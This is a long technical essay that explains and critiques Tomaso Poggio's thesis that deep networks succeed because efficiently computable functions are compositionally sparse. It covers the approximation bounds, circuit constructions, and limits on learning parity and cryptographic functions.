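# Tomaso Poggio's compositional sparsity thesis and why modern AI models work

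## The curse of dimensionality and Poggio's answer to it

Tomaso Poggio is a computational neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directs the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. He trained as a physicist in Genoa and went on to study the fly's visual system and the theory of vision. Since about 2015 he has worked on a mathematical explanation of why deep neural networks work.

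A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, spread over layers of simple units. A shallow network has one layer of units between input and output, and a deep network has several. Poggio argues that deep networks work because of a structure in the tasks people give them. Each task amounts to a function from inputs to outputs, and even if that function has many inputs, it can be built from many small functions that take only a few inputs each. He calls this property compositional sparsity. He holds that every function a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time has it, and that a deep network with suitable connections can exploit it.

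### Why functions of many inputs are hard to approximate

A network's target function is the input-output rule it should reproduce. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, give the example of a rule that takes an X-ray image and returns 1 if it shows a tumor and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write this rule down, but engineers have labeled images, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its answers fit the labels. Success depends on whether any setting of the parameters comes close to the target (approximation), whether training finds such a setting (optimization), and whether the trained network works on new images (generalization). Poggio's argument starts with approximation.

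Suppose a network must approximate a target function of d inputs, each between −1 and 1, to within ε everywhere. We have to assume something about the target, because we can't infer an arbitrary function's values at some points from its values at others. The usual assumption is smoothness, measured by the number m of bounded derivatives. When m = 1, the function's slope is bounded. If we cut each axis into about 1/ε pieces, the function hardly changes within each cell, so one stored number per cell is enough, but there are about (1/ε)^d cells. A smoother function allows larger cells, each with its own small polynomial, which reduces the number of cells to about ε^(−d/m).

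Shallow networks need parameters on this order too. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2017), in *When and Why Are Deep Networks Better than Shallow Ones?*, cite earlier work in approximation theory showing that no reasonable method does better if smoothness is all one knows about the target. The number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. For 1,000 inputs, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calculates 10^1000 parameters. Even a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

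Poggio (2023) acknowledges in *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that shallow networks also avoid the curse if the target function is extremely smooth, because the exponent stays small when m grows along with d. His own answer relies instead on the target's compositional sparsity.

### Functions composed of small functions

The standard example in the papers of 2016 and 2017 is a function of eight inputs with the form of a binary tree:

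f(x1, …, x8) = h7( h5( h1(x1, x2), h2(x3, x4) ), h6( h3(x5, x6), h4(x7, x8) ) )

Four functions each combine a pair of inputs, two more combine those results in pairs, and h7 combines the last two results into the output. These seven functions are the constituent functions of f. A constituent's arity is the number of inputs it takes, which is always 2 here. The computation graph of f is a diagram, with no loops, of which constituents feed into which.

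Poggio and his co-authors first called such functions "hierarchically local" and adopted the name "compositionally sparse" with a more general definition. In Poggio and Fraser's version, a function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many constituents (a number bounded by some fixed power of d), each of which depends on at most a constant number of variables. The graph need not be a tree, so several constituents may use the same intermediate result. The definition applies to a family of functions with ever larger d, such as the detection of a car in images of any size, because "polynomially many" and "constant" have no meaning for a single function with a fixed number of inputs.

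The wording on depth varies. The definition in *A Perspective* specifies a graph of "fixed depth". If that means constant depth, the output of a graph with arity k and depth L can depend on at most k^L inputs, so the class excludes even the binary tree once d is large. The argument works only if depth can grow with d.

Composition alone achieves little; a deep network avoids the curse of dimensionality because each constituent function takes only a few inputs. Even then, depth doesn't always help. Eight numbers can be added pair by pair, but a shallow network handles sums just as easily. The tree does help with multiplication, and Mhaskar and colleagues treat the product of all the inputs as the prototype. They also note that a chain of simple functions can be more complicated than the function it computes, in which case a shallow network is more efficient.

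### The approximation theorem

Mhaskar and colleagues compared the size of two networks that approximate a binary-tree function of d inputs within ε, where every constituent has smoothness m:

- a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−d/m) parameters;
- a deep network whose connections mirror the tree needs on the order of (d − 1) ε^(−2/m).

For eight inputs, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^8, or 100 million, against 7 × 10², or 700. The same formulas, again with m = 1, give:

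| Inputs d | Error ε | Shallow network | Deep network matching the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 100 million | 700 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 10^16 | 70,000 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 10^16 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10^1000 | 99,900 |

These numbers leave out constant factors, which depend on the derivatives of the target and on the type of unit, so they show how the requirements grow but don't estimate the sizes of actual networks.

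Each constituent has two inputs, so the rule for shallow networks applies to it with 2 in place of d, and a group of about ε^(−2/m) units reproduces it within ε. The deep network has d − 1 of these groups. In the picture of cells, it fills seven 10-by-10 grids, while the shallow network has to fill one eight-dimensional grid. The errors also stay small when the groups feed each other. For example, h5 receives the outputs of h1 and h2, and the groups P5, P1 and P2 approximate these three functions. Because the slope of h5 is bounded, giving it the slightly wrong outputs of P1 and P2 changes its value by at most a constant times ε. The mismatch between P5 and h5 adds at most another ε, so the total error is still at most a constant times ε.

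That constant can be large. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, bounds the accumulated error over L levels by L·K^(L−1)·ε, where K is the steepest slope of any constituent. A balanced tree with 1,024 inputs has ten levels, and with K = 2 the bound comes to 5,120ε. To compensate, every group would have to be some 5,000 times as accurate, which at m = 1 multiplies the parameter count by about 26 million. For a balanced tree this factor is still only polynomial in d, because the depth is log₂ d. In a chain of d steep constituents the bound would grow exponentially. (The theorem itself assumes constituents gentle enough that errors merely add up from level to level.)

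The result extends to any computation graph. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) shows that the deep network then needs about ε^(−a/m) parameters for each constituent function, where a is that function's number of inputs and m is its smoothness. The total is the sum over the graph, so the constituent with the largest a/m sets the exponent, and a single one with twenty inputs and little smoothness is enough to bring the curse back. The network's graph only has to contain the target's graph, not match it exactly, although all of the network's parameters then have to be trained.

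The comparison with shallow networks is weaker than the table suggests. The exponent d/m is a worst case over all functions of a given smoothness, and a shallow network might in principle approximate tree-like functions, a small subset of these, with fewer units. Poggio and colleagues thought it natural to assume that it cannot, and they collected cases with a proof. These include functions found by Matus Telgarsky and by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir that a deeper network computes with few units and a shallower one only with exponentially many. In his 2023 memo, Poggio also reports Mhaskar's reservation that ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative input and otherwise pass it on, can escape the dependence on dimension without being deep, unless one requires a recipe for constructing the network from values of the target. Depth therefore has a proven advantage for particular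 families of functions, but beyond them the advantage depends on what one counts as an approximation method.

Poggio and colleagues found some experimental support in convolutional networks, long the standard design for images. These networks resemble the tree in that each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, but they also use the same weights at every patch. To separate the effects of local connections and shared weights, the researchers trained two five-layer networks with local connections, one with shared weights and one without, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained fully connected networks of two and five layers. Both networks with local connections did clearly better than the fully connected ones, and sharing the weights made little difference. This is what one would expect if small arity matters most, but the experiment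 used only one data set, and performance after training depends on much that a theorem about approximation doesn't cover.

### Why should real tasks have this structure?

The theorem shows that if the target function is compositionally sparse, a deep network of moderate size can approximate it. It left open whether training would find that network. A bigger problem was that nobody had shown that recognizing a face or translating a sentence is a compositionally sparse function.

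One candidate explanation was physics. Many natural processes are local at each of a series of scales, with neighbors acting on neighbors, and perhaps questions about the world inherit this structure. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio found it likely in their conference paper that many phenomena fit this description, but listed as an open question whether this follows from the basic equations of physics. The longer review of the same year is more skeptical and calls the set of arguments from physics "unsatisfactory", partly because local rules, applied repeatedly, can carry out any computation. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a simple neighbor rule, is an example. Locality in nature therefore does not guarantee that an efficient description exists.

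The review's own conjecture was that the structure comes from the brain. A neuron cannot collect signals from the entire visual field, so the cortex has to work with local connections in a hierarchy. Evolution would have favored this wiring because it solved enough of the problems that mattered for survival, and people would then pose, and put into language, the kinds of problems such a brain can handle. The review acknowledged that these arguments were not yet rigorous. The conjecture is also incomplete, since it does not explain why networks can predict how proteins fold, which no cortex evolved to do.

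The review does contain the beginning of a different answer. It notes that all computable functions are compositional in a broad sense, because they are built from a few primitive operations, but it doesn't pursue the point because this generic compositionality does not guarantee good approximation. The argument still needed a limit on how many operations the computation may take.

### From the 2017 theorem to the 2026 lectures

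Poggio supplied that limit in a memo from his MIT center, issued in October 2022 and revised in March 2023. He claimed there that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, and conjectured that transformers, the networks behind current language models, use their attention mechanism to pick out the few inputs relevant to each step.

Poggio's 2024 article with the mathematician Maia Fraser, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, added the formal definition given above. Poggio and Fraser also concluded that the main challenge in machine learning may be to discover the sparse graph. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) contains a proposed counterexample, the path of a mass under the gravity of many others, which does not depend on a "few constituent functions" with few inputs each. This is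 a fair objection to the informal wording, but it looks weaker under the formal definition, because a simulation computes the pull between two bodies at a time, adds the pulls in pairs and repeats this for each time step. Each operation takes few inputs, and the number of operations is polynomial as long as the number of time steps is.

In February 2025, Poggio and Xu (2025) issued a memo of corrections, *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*. They wrote that the general claims were right but that some earlier statements "may have been imprecise and thus potentially misleading", and restated them with definitions and proofs. (The center's page lists both authors, but the MIT library record lists only Poggio.) At the machine-learning conference ICML that summer, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Dubach and Poggio (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning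 Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, urged other theorists to adopt the idea. They also offered a proof of what they called a conjecture from the Bulletin article, although that article had presented it as a theorem and left the proof to another paper.

The byline of the October 2025 paper lists Tomaso Poggio and OpenAI's model GPT-5. The paper contributes a version of the claim for inputs and outputs of fixed precision, in which each constituent function takes at most three arguments.

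Poggio made his broadest statements of the thesis in January 2026. In *A Perspective*, he extended it to essentially everything that digital computers can compute or learn in practice, and added a testable prediction about how sparse a transformer's weights can be made. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (2026), a blog essay he wrote with the neuroscientist John Gabrieli, added a second principle, genericity, to explain why training succeeds. Poggio and Gabrieli place present-day AI somewhere between Volta's battery of 1800 and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, because it has useful devices but no theory.

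The essay announces a series based on a book of twenty-six lectures. By March 2026 the draft of the book had grown to thirty, under the byline "Tomaso Poggio with Gemini (and ChatGPT)". In *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, Poggio (2026) writes that the core ideas are his own. He would give a model a rough note to expand, then revise the result over several rounds, often to restore claims that the model had softened toward the consensus. He warns readers that the draft contains errors and lacks references, and that the model could easily invent citations.

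## The claim that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse

Poggio's case that ordinary tasks are compositionally sparse assumes that they are efficiently computable. A function is efficiently computable if some algorithm, given the bits of the input and a desired precision, returns the output to that precision in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. Poggio claims that every such function is compositionally sparse. The proof is short and mostly textbook computer science.

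### From a Turing machine to a network

The fullest version is in the October 2025 paper. Poggio first fixes the precision at n bits for each input coordinate and q bits for the output, so that f maps bit strings to bit strings. He assumes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, computes f in polynomial time. The machine has a tape of cells with one symbol each, a head that sits on one cell, and a finite number of internal states. In each step it reads the symbol under the head, looks up a fixed rule, writes a symbol, changes its state and moves the head by at most one cell.

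Next, we write the whole run as a table with one row for each time step. The small machine below checks whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. The word after a symbol marks the head's position and gives the machine's state.

| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, even | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 0, odd | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, odd | blank |
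| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blank, even |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, stop |

The content of cell 2 at time 1, for example, depends only on cells 1, 2 and 3 at time 0. The head was on cell 1, read a 1, switched from even to odd and moved right. Cells farther away can't matter, because the head moves at most one cell per step. Every entry is therefore a function of three entries in the row above, and the table is a computation graph with arity 3. The graph has no loops, since each row depends only on the one before.

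A machine that runs for 1,000 steps can reach about 1,000 cells, so its table has about a million of these local nodes. In general, T steps give about T² nodes, and if T is polynomial in the number of input bits, so is T². Nearly all the nodes just copy a cell's entry from the previous step. In each step, only the cell the head leaves and the cell it enters can change, so at most 2,000 of the million entries involve a change. But which entries change depends on the input, and the graph has to be the same for all inputs.

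The entries are still symbols, while a Boolean circuit works on bits. In the example, a cell can hold three symbols and carry four markings (even, odd, stop, or no head), so its twelve possible contents fit into four bits. A node turns the twelve bits of three cells into four new bits by a fixed rule, and a small circuit of gates with two or three inputs can carry out any such rule. The size of this circuit depends on the machine and not on the length of the input, so it multiplies the million by a constant.

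In *Position*, Danhofer and his co-authors start from a smaller construction, with about T log T gates, or roughly 10,000 for 1,000 steps, again times a constant. They allow gates with many inputs and then split them up. For example, an AND of twelve bits becomes a tree of eleven two-input ANDs, four levels deep.

The last step turns the circuit into a neural network. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a ReLU unit that receives x + y − 1 outputs their AND exactly, and 1 − x gives NOT. Any circuit can be built from these two operations. Connecting them in the same way as the circuit's gates gives a network of polynomial size and depth that computes f to within 2^(−q).

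Poggio's earlier proofs were less detailed. In *Foundations of Deep Learning*, the January 2023 version of his memo, Poggio (2023) took each constituent function to be one read-write step of the machine and didn't elaborate. This isn't quite enough, because which cell the machine reads depends on everything it has done before, so a single step could involve any cell on the tape. The table avoids this problem by giving each cell its own node at each moment. By March 2023, Poggio had added a proof using circuits, which he credited to the computer scientist Eran Malach.

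### Bits in place of real numbers

The October 2025 definition bounds the running time by a polynomial in n + q for a fixed number d of input coordinates, but the curse of dimensionality concerns what happens as d grows. This is easy to fix by counting all d·n input bits, as Poggio does in *A Perspective*, and the proof does not change.

A more serious limit is that the network receives the bits of x, not x itself. A network that takes real numbers would need an added part to extract the bits. A ReLU network cannot do this exactly, because its output varies continuously with its input, whereas the first bit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. Even with digital images, which are stored as bits, engineers feed a network the brightness values as numbers, so the network in the proof takes a different kind of input from the networks used in practice.

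As printed, the theorem states that the error is at most 2^(−q) for every real x in the unit cube. That can't hold in general, because the network gives the same output for any two inputs that agree in their first n bits, although f may take quite different values there. In *Sparse Compositionality*, a set of slides for his MIT course, Poggio (2025) avoids the problem by measuring the error only at inputs that have an n-bit encoding. The draft lectures likewise separate a "safe discrete-grid result" from a "conditional continuous result".

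The condition, known as a Lipschitz condition, bounds the slope of f. If f changes by at most K times the change in its input, then rounding x to n bits adds an error of at most K·2^(−n). In a remark, Poggio sets n = log(1/ε) and concludes that the error is at most ε everywhere, but this neglects K. With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, his choice gives ten bits and leaves an error of about 0.1. Using eight more bits per input coordinate and an eleventh output bit brings the error below 0.001. Adding these bits takes little extra computation, so the result still holds for functions of moderate slope. For a function that jumps, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis, no number of bits guarantees the right answer close to the jump.

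### Depth and accumulated error

No version of the proof establishes the "fixed depth" that the definition in *A Perspective* requires. The table of a 1,000-step computation has 1,000 levels, not counting the gates inside each node. The box of results in the same article gives the version that the proof supports, in which size and depth are both polynomial.

In the course slides, Poggio claims "constant or logarithmic depth" for every function in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Constant depth can't be enough for all of them, because the output could then depend on only a fixed number of inputs. The claim of logarithmic depth is far stronger than the theorem he proves. Problems that have circuits of small arity and logarithmic depth form a class called NC¹, which complexity theorists have generally expected to be smaller than P because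 some computations seem to need their steps done one after another.

Depth also makes it harder to combine the circuit result with the approximation theorem. The theorem's error bound, L·K^(L−1)·ε, was only a minor problem for the ten-level tree of the previous section. For 1,000 levels and a steepest constituent slope of K = 2, which is the slope of the ReLU version of AND when both inputs change together, the bound is about 5 × 10^303 times ε. To guarantee the target error, each constituent's error would have to be about 10^(−304) times that target, which for two inputs and m = 1 multiplies the constituent's parameters by roughly 10^608. The actual error may be far smaller than this worst case, but the theorem no longer guarantees a useful accuracy for a network of practical size.

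Boolean gates avoid this problem because their inputs are supposed to be 0 or 1. The ReLU version of AND adds no error on those values. Even with imperfect gates, a unit can push a value of 0.9 back toward 1 before passing it on, which is how digital hardware keeps long computations reliable. Poggio estimates that the size of an approximate gate grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so 304 extra decimal places require about 1,000 extra bits.

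The conclusion that a polynomial-size network exists is therefore correct for inputs given as bits, but it does not depend on the smooth approximation rates. Poggio and Fraser reach their version of it by combining the two theorems as if both used the same kind of constituent function, but one uses smooth functions of real numbers and the other uses lookup tables with at most eight rows.

### The converse needs a further condition

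In 2023 Poggio wrote that compositional sparsity and efficient computability are equivalent for computable functions, and his article with Fraser repeats this. The course slides shorten it to the statement that P equals the set of compositionally sparse Boolean functions. The argument for the converse, that compositionally sparse functions are efficiently computable, is that such a function has a deep network of polynomial size, which a Turing machine can simulate layer by layer.

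A machine must first obtain the network, but the definition of compositional sparsity requires only that a small graph exist at every input size d, and provides no method for finding it. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, the d-th function in a family could ignore its input and return 1 if program d eventually halts, and 0 otherwise. Each function in this family is a constant, which a single gate can produce. Yet no algorithm computes the family, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

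Restricting the claim to computable functions excludes this example but not similar ones. One can replace the halting problem with a problem that an algorithm can solve, but only in exponential time. The functions are again constants with trivial graphs, but no polynomial-time algorithm computes the family.

The equivalence is correct once we add a condition that complexity theorists call uniformity, which requires a single efficient algorithm to write down the graph for any given size. The table of a Turing machine satisfies this condition because the same local rule fills every entry. In October 2025, Poggio mentioned uniformity in a remark, observed that it holds, and stated his main theorem in one direction only. Omitting the condition hardly affects his account of deep learning, which relies on the step from efficient computability to compositional sparsity and rarely on the reverse.

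### Does the theorem cover too much?

Danhofer and his co-authors describe compositional sparsity as "surprisingly mild" and "not very restrictive". They consider this a strength because a mild assumption covers many tasks. One objection is that a property shared by everything a computer can do in reasonable time cannot explain why networks do well at some tasks and badly at others. For example, the function that encrypts a message with a fixed secret key is efficiently computable and hence compositionally sparse, but its designers intend it to be impossible to learn from examples. The section of *Position* on alternative views discusses rival theories of deep learning but does not address this objection.

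The definition is broader still for real-valued functions. Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in 1957 that every continuous function of d variables can be built from sums and functions of one variable. For eight variables, 136 inner functions and 17 outer ones suffice. Every continuous function therefore meets the definition in the Bulletin article as written, because it limits the number and arity of the constituents but not their smoothness. Poggio discusses this result in an appendix to the 2023 memo. The inner functions are so jagged that no network could approximate them efficiently, so he requires smooth constituents there. A limit on precision, as in the circuit proof, serves the same purpose.

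The proof also reveals little about any particular task. Its constituent functions compute the contents of cells on a Turing machine's tape, and most of them only copy what was already there. Compositional sparsity was attractive because it suggested a more meaningful hierarchy, in which edges form parts and parts form objects. A function usually has many sparse graphs, and the theorem guarantees one of the least informative. It also gives no reason to favor neural networks, since ordinary computer programs and Boolean circuits can represent the same functions with polynomial resources. The draft lectures list "Small circuits (tautological)" among the theorem's consequences.

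The argument may also be circular. In *A Perspective*, Poggio writes that AI algorithms are efficiently computable "by construction", because they run on digital computers, and infers that any function a model computes must be compositionally sparse. This is true of every network. A unit with 1,000 inputs multiplies each by a weight and adds the results, which takes 999 two-number additions. When the computation is broken into such steps, every step has small arity, even in a fully connected network with random weights. If we explain a network's success with X-rays by the compositional sparsity of the function it computes, the same explanation applies to a network that fails at the same task.

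To avoid this circularity, the thesis has to be about the target function, here the rule that connects X-ray images with tumors. There must be a reason to think that an efficient algorithm could approximate this rule, other than that a network has already done so. Radiologists provide one, since they read such images in minutes with brains of limited size. But Poggio is careful about inferences from brains. He considers language and reasoning natural candidates for efficient computation, while emotions, drives and the regulation of the body might require exponential resources to compute.

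Poggio answers the charge of triviality by arguing that the class, though it looks large, excludes almost all functions. He calls it "exponentially smaller" than the set of all continuous functions of many variables. Both sets are infinite, so the comparison becomes clear only at finite precision, where one can count the functions in each.

A yes-or-no function of 20 bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. In a circuit with 1,000 two-input gates, each gate computes one of 16 possible functions of two bits, and each of its two inputs comes from one of at most 1,020 places, either an input bit or another gate. That gives fewer than 2^24 choices per gate and at most 2^24,000 circuits, so circuits of this size can compute fewer than 1 in 2^1,000,000 of the functions. By the same count, nearly all functions of 20 bits need more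 than 30,000 gates.

This answers the charge that the thesis is empty. Almost no function has a circuit of 1,000 gates, so the claim that a task has one would be false if, for example, coin flips had set the task's outputs. In the prologue to the draft lectures, Poggio calls his two principles "logical inevitabilities". The step from efficient computation to a sparse graph is logically inevitable, but whether an efficient computation can diagnose tumors is an empirical question.

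The count gives weaker support for sparsity in particular, because any class whose members have 24,000-bit descriptions contains at most 2^24,000 functions. Fully connected networks with 1,000 parameters of 24 bits each are such a class, and so are three-kilobyte computer programs. The encryption function also belongs to the tiny minority of functions with small circuits, so the count does not distinguish it from face recognition.

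A small class does help with learning, because a limited number of examples can single out a good candidate. By a standard bound, if a learner finds a 1,000-gate circuit that fits about 166,000 random examples, then with 99 percent confidence that circuit is wrong on at most a tenth of all inputs. Going from 20 input bits to 40 raises the number of possible inputs from a million to a trillion, but raises the number of examples needed only to about 167,000. The class therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality in the amount of data as well as in the number of parameters. However, the bound applies only if the learner can find a circuit that fits, and 2^24,000 candidates are too many to try one by one.

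## Whether training can find the compositional structure

In Poggio Lab's *Deep Learning Theory* (2024), the slides for a class on training, Poggio asks when stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn the sparse networks that exist according to approximation theory. SGD, the standard training method, takes a few examples at a time and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error on them. Poggio's "guiding conjecture" is that compositional sparsity helps with training as well as approximation, but he adds that this may be wrong.

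### Nine gates and 17 trillion subsets

Suppose every input consists of 100 random bits, and ten of them, unknown to the learner, determine the label. The label is the parity of those ten bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. An XOR gate returns the parity of two bits, so nine XOR gates can compute the label. Few functions of ten variables have a simpler graph, but the ten bits could be any of about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets.

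Sixty random examples almost certainly rule out every wrong subset, so the hard part is finding the right one, not getting enough data. A learner that guesses nine of the ten bits correctly gets no hint that it is close, because its predictions agree with the labels half the time, just as they would if all ten were wrong. A computer that tests a million subsets per second could get through them all in 200 days, but for 20 hidden bits among 1,000 there are about 3 × 10^41 subsets.

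SGD has the same problem. At each step, the change to a parameter depends on how strongly the labels correlate with some function of the input. Parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of any one function with all 17 trillion parities add up to at most 1 (if we scale the function to a mean square of 1). The typical correlation with the hidden parity is therefore at most about 2.4 × 10^(−7), and it takes about 17 trillion examples to distinguish that from chance. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, generalized this kind of argument into a theorem. They measure how well, on average, one function from a class predicts another, and prove that certain deep learning algorithms fail if this number shrinks faster than any polynomial, with parity as the extreme case.

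Parity is hard for learners that rely on correlations, but other algorithms solve it easily. According to *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, an undergraduate could solve it in polynomial time. Each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in 100 unknowns that record which bits belong to the subset. If all the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination on 110 examples finds the subset with a probability above 99.9 percent.

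A larger network does not remove the obstacle. The 2024 slides present theorems by Y. Cooper and Quynh Nguyen on networks with more parameters than examples. Such networks generally have many parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly, and if the first layer has at least twice as many units as there are examples, all these settings lie in one connected valley. This helps explain why training reaches zero error so reliably. But a large network can fit 1,000 examples of the hidden parity in countless ways, and nearly all of these fits do no better than guessing on new inputs.

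### Functions that no efficient method can learn

Encryption functions are harder to learn than parity because they have no shortcut like Gaussian elimination. The relevant theorem, which goes back to Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali (1986), assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and the usual candidate is multiplying two large primes.

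One can use a one-way function to build a generator that stretches a short secret key into a random-looking string twice as long. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali cut this string in half and let the first input bit choose which half becomes the next key. The second input bit chooses a half of the string generated from that key, and so on. With 100 input bits, this tree has 2^100 endpoints, but computing any one of them takes only 100 uses of the generator. The resulting function has a circuit of polynomial size. They proved that anyone who could efficiently distinguish its outputs from coin flips could also break the generator. An efficient learner that predicted new outputs clearly better than chance could distinguish them from coin flips, so no such learner exists, whatever kind of network or program it uses.

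*Position* accepts this result and concludes that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. Poggio makes the same point in his 2025 course slides, where he calls learning from input-output pairs "impossible in general" under cryptographic assumptions.

Poggio words the claim more strongly in *A Perspective*, half a year after *Position*, writing that gradient-based optimization avoids the curse of dimensionality "because of the non-exponential number of parameters". The hidden parity contradicts this inference, because nine gates need only a few dozen parameters and the search is still enormous. He adds that training often needs large, dense networks to find the sparse solution, but the bound on correlations applies to each unit of a dense network too. In the October 2025 paper, he describes training as a hierarchical search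 over a space of polynomial size, but the number of ways to wire a polynomial-size circuit is exponential.

A theorem in *A Perspective* concludes with the "practical learnability of the composite function", provided the data expose the dependencies inside each constituent function. Because of this condition, which input-output pairs generally don't meet, the theorem doesn't contradict the 1986 result.

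### Labels for every gate

Suppose the examples of the hidden parity also record the output of each of the nine gates, and suppose every gate is known to be an XOR. The first gate combines two of the 100 bits, so there are 4,950 pairs to test. The next gate may also use the first gate's output, which raises the number of pairs to 5,050. All nine gates together require about 48,000 tests instead of 17 trillion. With 25 examples, the chance that any wrong pair also fits the data is at most about 1 in 700.

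Eran Malach used this idea in a 2023 theorem about next-token predictors, which generate a sequence one symbol (token) at a time, using their earlier output as input. *Position* summarizes the theorem as saying that for every efficiently computable function, there is a dataset on which even a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it. A linear predictor computes a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and compares it with a threshold.

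Such a predictor cannot compute XOR in one step, but it can in two. It first writes the AND of the bits a and b, which is 1 when a + b exceeds 1.5. The XOR is then a + b − 2·AND, another weighted sum. For the hidden parity, the predictor writes eighteen tokens, the last of which is the answer. A linear rule computes each token, and standard methods learn such rules efficiently from correct examples. The steps have to be reliable, because at 99 percent accuracy per token, all eighteen tokens are correct only about 83 percent of the time.

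Poggio restates Malach's theorem in terms of computation graphs. His dataset contains the result of every gate, and the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of gates. He regards the theorem as a special case of his own result that efficiently computable functions have sparse graphs. That result supplies the list of gates, but the model learns to compute them from the labeled gate results in the dataset.

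Whoever produces those labels for the hidden parity must already know the ten bits and choose an order in which to combine them. The labels correspond to one of 34,459,425 binary trees that combine those bits, all of which compute the same parity. For X-rays and tumors, nobody knows a graph from which to generate such labels. Malach's theorem therefore moves the problem of finding the structure from the learner to whoever prepares the data.

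Danhofer and his co-authors conjecture that chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer, works this way. In their view, it splits a compositionally sparse problem into parts that are each easy to learn, while predicting the answer directly is a dense problem that is hard, and perhaps impossible, to learn. To support this, they sketch an argument that starts by dividing the possible inputs into groups and giving each group its own simpler function. Any function can be divided this way, even an encryption function, so they still have to assume that each group's function depends on only a few variables.

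An observation they cite also complicates the contrast between step-by-step and direct prediction. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal activity represented Texas before it answered "Austin". The model had combined two steps without writing down the first. Both facts had presumably appeared separately in its training text, so text may supply the parts of a computation even where no author writes the steps in sequence.

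Whether ordinary text supplies enough intermediate results is an empirical question. *Position* calls the large text collections used for training "natural candidates" for datasets with intermediate results, but does not measure how often they contain such results. Worked solutions in mathematics and commented computer code are favorable cases, but even there, writers skip what they consider obvious, and a written step usually covers far more than one gate. The paper lists how much intermediate supervision learning needs among its open questions.

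Intermediate labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the convolutional networks in the 2017 experiment on small photographs learned from pictures and class names alone, with no labels for edges or parts. Their local connections helped in a different way, by narrowing the search. Similarly, if a learner knows that the ten hidden bits are consecutive, only 91 of the 17 trillion subsets remain. But fully connected networks learned something from the same photographs without that restriction, so the pictures and class names must also contain usable clues.

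### Shifting the origin

Poggio's second principle, genericity, is meant to explain where such clues come from. Poggio and Gabrieli call a function generic if it does not depend on a special choice of origin for its input variables. They expect such functions to have simple components, such as linear terms, that are strong enough to give training a direction from the start.

Parity illustrates the idea if we write the bits as +1 and −1, with −1 in place of 1. The parity of two bits is then the product x1·x2, which contains no linear term. If we shift the origin by a, it becomes

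(x1 + a)(x2 + a) = x1·x2 + a·x1 + a·x2 + a²

and each variable now has a linear term of size a. For a product of k variables, the size is a^(k−1). With k = 10 and a = 0.5, that is about 0.002.

The shift makes the bits favor one value. If every bit is +1 in 75 percent of the examples, its average is 0.5, and each of the ten hidden bits has a correlation of about 0.0017 with the label, while the other 90 have none. A learner can now examine the bits one at a time and pick out the right ten with 99 percent confidence from about 20 million examples. For 20 hidden bits, however, the correlation is a thousand times weaker, and the learner needs about 20 trillion examples.

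The general principle behind this, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that the distribution of the inputs affects which features count as simple, or "low degree". A standard algorithm estimates the correlation of the label with every product of a few inputs. To find the hidden parity in uniformly random bits, it would have to check about 19 trillion products of up to ten bits, whereas the ten linear terms are enough to reveal it when the bits are biased. According to the same text, the existence of a good low-degree predictor doesn't establish that a given training algorithm will find a useful representation.

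In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved a version of the idea that includes training. Their target functions depend on k of d input bits, where k stays fixed as d grows. Each bit has its own random average between −η and η. With high probability over these averages, every relevant bit has a linear term in the target, of order η^(k−1) in the worst case. A two-layer ReLU network can learn the target from about d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas learning from uniformly random bits can require on the order of d^(k−1). The proof covers training the first layer for one step and then the second layer to convergence.

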